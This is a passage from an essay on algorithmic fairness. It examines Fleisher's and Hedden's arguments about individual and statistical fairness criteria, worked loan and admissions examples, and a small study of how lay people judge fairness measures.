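His simplest argument is that treating people alike can still be unfair. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants similarly, yet those who could have succeeded there have good reason to complain. Defendants would too if the makers of a risk tool added a large, unjustified amount to everyone's score. Rejecting everyone also satisfies statistical parity, so the college example counts against defining fairness as parity as well.

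A defender could answer that these decisions are wrong without being *unfair*. Some complaints are comparative, about how someone fares relative to others, while others are about what a person deserves regardless of anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds and treats the choice between the words "fairness" and "justice" as a matter of terminology. Fleisher replies that if a rejected applicant called the treatment unfair, nobody would feel the need to correct them. He adds that a notion of fairness that allows such decisions would be less useful for making algorithms ethical. Someone who loses to a weaker member of their own group has a comparative complaint, which is about fairness whether or not fairness also covers the other kind.

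Fleisher then compares two universities. At one, a model learns to prefer white applicants, which makes its predictions of success more accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, partly to make up for unequal access to test preparation, so that a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric. To prefer one practice to the other, we have to judge which uses of race are fair before we can build the metric. We therefore can't use the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment to work out what fairness requires unless we already know a good deal about fairness.

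Fleisher points out that learning the similarity metric from many people's judgements would average out random errors but not shared prejudices. He also argues that some moral values have no common scale, so if several of them matter for a decision, no single number can express how similar two people are.

He is more favourable to individual fairness in the case of a college that picks minority applicants at random. He finds this unfair, particularly to the hard-working minority applicants the college turns away. As with Dwork and colleagues' self-fulfilling prophecy, individual fairness forbids random selection only because it compares people across groups.

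Other work also suggests that the two families of measures differ less than they seem to. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that an institution that predicts scores can gerrymander individual fairness too, and argues that it is a very weak notion for some choices of features and metric. Eva, in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, shows that Dwork and colleagues' condition is closely related to a group criterion that compares the gap in average scores with the gap in base rates.

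### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a similar doubt about group criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines that everyone receives a coin at random and goes to one of two rooms at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, an algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair because no algorithm could predict better and it doesn't use room assignments.

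In the following case, the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration, since 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and likewise for the other scores. The violations arise because Room B has more people whose coins are hard to predict, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

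The example also shows what enforcing a criterion would do within a room. Suppose a prediction of heads comes with a prize. To give room A the error rates of room B, the algorithm would have to predict heads for only about 63% of the people in A with a 0.75 coin, and for 30% of those with a 0.125 coin. Some people would then lose the prize while others in the same room with much worse coins received it, and nobody in room B would gain anything. Statistical parity would do less harm, because the algorithm could reach it by taking the prize from two of the twelve people with a 0.75 coin, without giving it to anyone with a worse coin.

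Hedden's conclusion leaves open whether the losers in room A have been wronged. He asks only whether an algorithm is unfair to people because of their group, and he notes that people can be treated unfairly for reasons unrelated to any group, or for no reason at all.

His argument also concerns predictions, not the decisions based on them. If accurate predictions lead to bad results for a disadvantaged group, he thinks it may be better to leave the predictions alone and change something else. He compares this to a city that charges for driving at rush hour and cuts taxes for low earners, instead of complicating the charge with exemptions. He suggests, among other things, using different cut-offs for different groups, which would also preserve the order within each group. Retraining the model might not. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further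 and argues that the debate about making algorithms fair focuses on the wrong thing, because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's argument works only for predictions based on a person's own data. Someone can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot keep releasing the same defendant, so it has to rely on what similar defendants did. Viganò and colleagues argue that predictions based on other people's data are open to a moral objection, because people have some right to be treated as individuals. If so, Hedden has not shown that criteria such as equalized odds are unnecessary for fairness in most real algorithms, though this does not establish that any of them is required.

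A version of the argument in Hedden's paper partly answers this reply. If borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms, the error rates of any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults can differ between the rooms. The algorithm is still not unfair to anyone because of their room, even though its predictions come from other people's data. Defenders of the criteria therefore need to explain why race or sex is different from a room. Hedden mentions some differences, including a history of oppression and the influence of race and gender on people's features. The right to be treated as an individual is also an awkward basis for a group criterion, because someone who loses to a weaker member of their own group could appeal to the same right.

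In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts the one remaining criterion, calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently.

### Reasons to accept a cost within a group

Even if parity is not part of the definition of fairness, an institution may have good reasons to pursue it, such as correcting past injustice. If employers have shut women out of a profession for decades, a rule that brings many women in now may be worth using even if it does not always choose the best of them. Lipton and colleagues' model that favoured long hair rejected some experienced women, but it closed the gap in hiring rates between women and men. Most women who wanted to be hired would have had better chances under this model than under the original one.

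The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a related reason, that a decision can wrong people by compounding an injustice they have already suffered. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that neither her account nor statistical criteria distinguish between two algorithms that seem morally different.

An institution may also distrust its data. If test scores are poor predictors of performance, choosing a lower-scoring member of a group over a higher-scoring one does less harm than it seems to. With a test that predicts performance as weakly as the GATB, the higher scorer is often not the better worker. The institution then has less reason to follow the ranking, but it still has no reason to prefer the lower scorer, who is more likely to be the worse worker.

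Finally, some harms may fall on groups themselves, because people may care about their group's position, as Kanbur argued about incomes. Hedden notes that even a fair algorithm can reinforce harmful stereotypes by drawing attention to differences between groups. He also says it is not obvious that fairness is owed to groups rather than to the people in them. Either way, the benefits to a group depend mainly on how many of its members an institution selects, and choosing the strongest members would usually increase those benefits.

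These reasons support parity, but none of them supports choosing a weaker member of a group over a stronger one when the institution could have chosen the stronger one and kept parity. They can justify the harm only when it is hard to avoid, for instance because the law forbids separate cut-offs, quotas for race and gender overlap, or the institution has good grounds for a criterion such as sufficiency that forces some departure from the ranking. Even then, someone has to show that the gain is large enough. Kasy and Abebe's objection, that group criteria ignore inequality within groups, applies to anyone who counts only the gain in parity.

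### Losing to someone in your own group

A person who loses out within a group can answer that averages do not help them. Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical criteria give meaningful guarantees only to the "average" member of a marginalized group. Binns observes that when an institution picks people at random to reach the number it needs, the better-qualified people it turns away may belong to the disadvantaged group as well as the advantaged one.

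In the example with eight loans and twenty applicants, suppose the bank lends to A's top four and holds a lottery in B. Two rejected applicants could then complain. A's fifth applicant, who has a 0.75 chance of repaying, gets nothing, while several people in B with lower chances get loans. B's top applicant, at 0.90, also gets nothing, while B's ninth, at 0.10, gets a loan.

The bank can give A's fifth applicant a reason for at least part of the loss. It wanted equal rates, so it had only four loans for A, and four people in A ranked higher. The applicant may reject that reason, but the bank has no similar reason to give B's top applicant, because lending to B's top four would have achieved the same parity. If parity was meant to help B, she has also lost out under a policy meant to benefit people like her. The bank could easily have avoided this harm, so her complaint seems stronger than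 that of A's fifth applicant.

She may have both complaints, because the bank treated her worse than similar applicants in A and worse than weaker applicants in her own group. If she had belonged to A, an estimate of 0.90 would have got her a loan, since the bank was careful with that group.

Some people will still think that A's fifth applicant has the more serious grievance, because the bank set a different standard for A and they object to any decision that depends on race or sex. US employment law is closer to this view, since it bans adjusting test scores by group. The law gives weaker protection to people who lose out within their own group, but this does not show that B's top applicant has suffered less.

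The complaint within the group is also weaker in some circumstances. If the bank picks someone at 0.70 over someone at 0.80, the difference may be smaller than the error in the estimates. If sufficiency requires that choice, the rejected person's objection is to sufficiency, and the bank has to explain why it did not choose a rule such as statistical parity, which would have kept the order intact. Sometimes the complaint is not valid at all. If the college admits Omar instead of Nina because it knows how much adversity lowered his score, Nina has not lost to a weaker applicant, even though her score is higher.

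### What people say when asked

Philosophers often test a principle against their own reactions to a case, but the people whom algorithms affect may react differently. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess the fairness of a credit-rating model. In individual, in-person sessions, participants thought aloud while using a prototype program. They chose and ranked the features that mattered for fairness, picked a fairness measure for each one, and decided how much unfairness to tolerate. The data covered 1,000 people and 20 features, two of which, age and gender, are legally protected.

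The participants cared about many features that the law does not protect. They chose different fairness measures for different contexts, and some preferred to design their own measures. They disagreed about how much unfairness to accept, but were generally stricter than experts. According to Luo and colleagues, experts often apply the same measure to every feature and accept a difference between groups if one group's selection rate is at least 80% of the other's, or if the gap is no more than ten percentage points.

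Participants in the study did not have to choose between parity and fair treatment within a group, but their answers bear on that choice. If people want fairness for many features at once, and not only equal rates for men and women, a bank that meets their wishes is less likely to overlook a subgroup. But as the example with race and gender quotas showed, meeting several parity requirements together can force an institution to pass over stronger members of each broad group. People who want strict limits for many features may not realize this. The study had 26 participants, so it can show how people reason but not how common each view is in the population.

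According to Luo and colleagues, earlier surveys mostly asked people to pick their favourite from a short list of fairness measures, in scenarios that included loans, crime prediction, health care, scholarships and child protection. Some researchers tested whether people's preferences changed when they learned an applicant's race, and others asked how much accuracy people would give up for fairness. In one child protection scenario with three group measures, participants preferred the same measure regardless of the protected feature. Most of these studies avoided the mathematics behind the measures. Luo and colleagues say that trade-offs between fairness for one feature and fairness for another have been little studied.

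Someone who prefers statistical parity on such a list may be imagining a bank that picks the best applicants in each group. To find out whether people would accept harm within a group, researchers would have to show them that harm. Researchers could present two choices with the same selection rate, B's top four and a random four from B, and ask how unfair each is. They could then vary whether the bank could have avoided the harm, and whether the rejected applicant lost out to someone in the same group or another one. The answers would show whether the public shares the view that B's top applicant has the stronger complaint.

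Such answers could help an institution choose a rule that the people affected will accept. They could also inform a similarity metric, which Dwork and colleagues wanted to keep open to public revision. They could not establish whether adversity lowered Omar's score or whether the bank's estimates are accurate, because those are questions of fact. A majority's approval would not make a rule fair either, because Fleisher's warning about shared prejudice applies to surveys too, and the majority may include few of the people who would lose their place.
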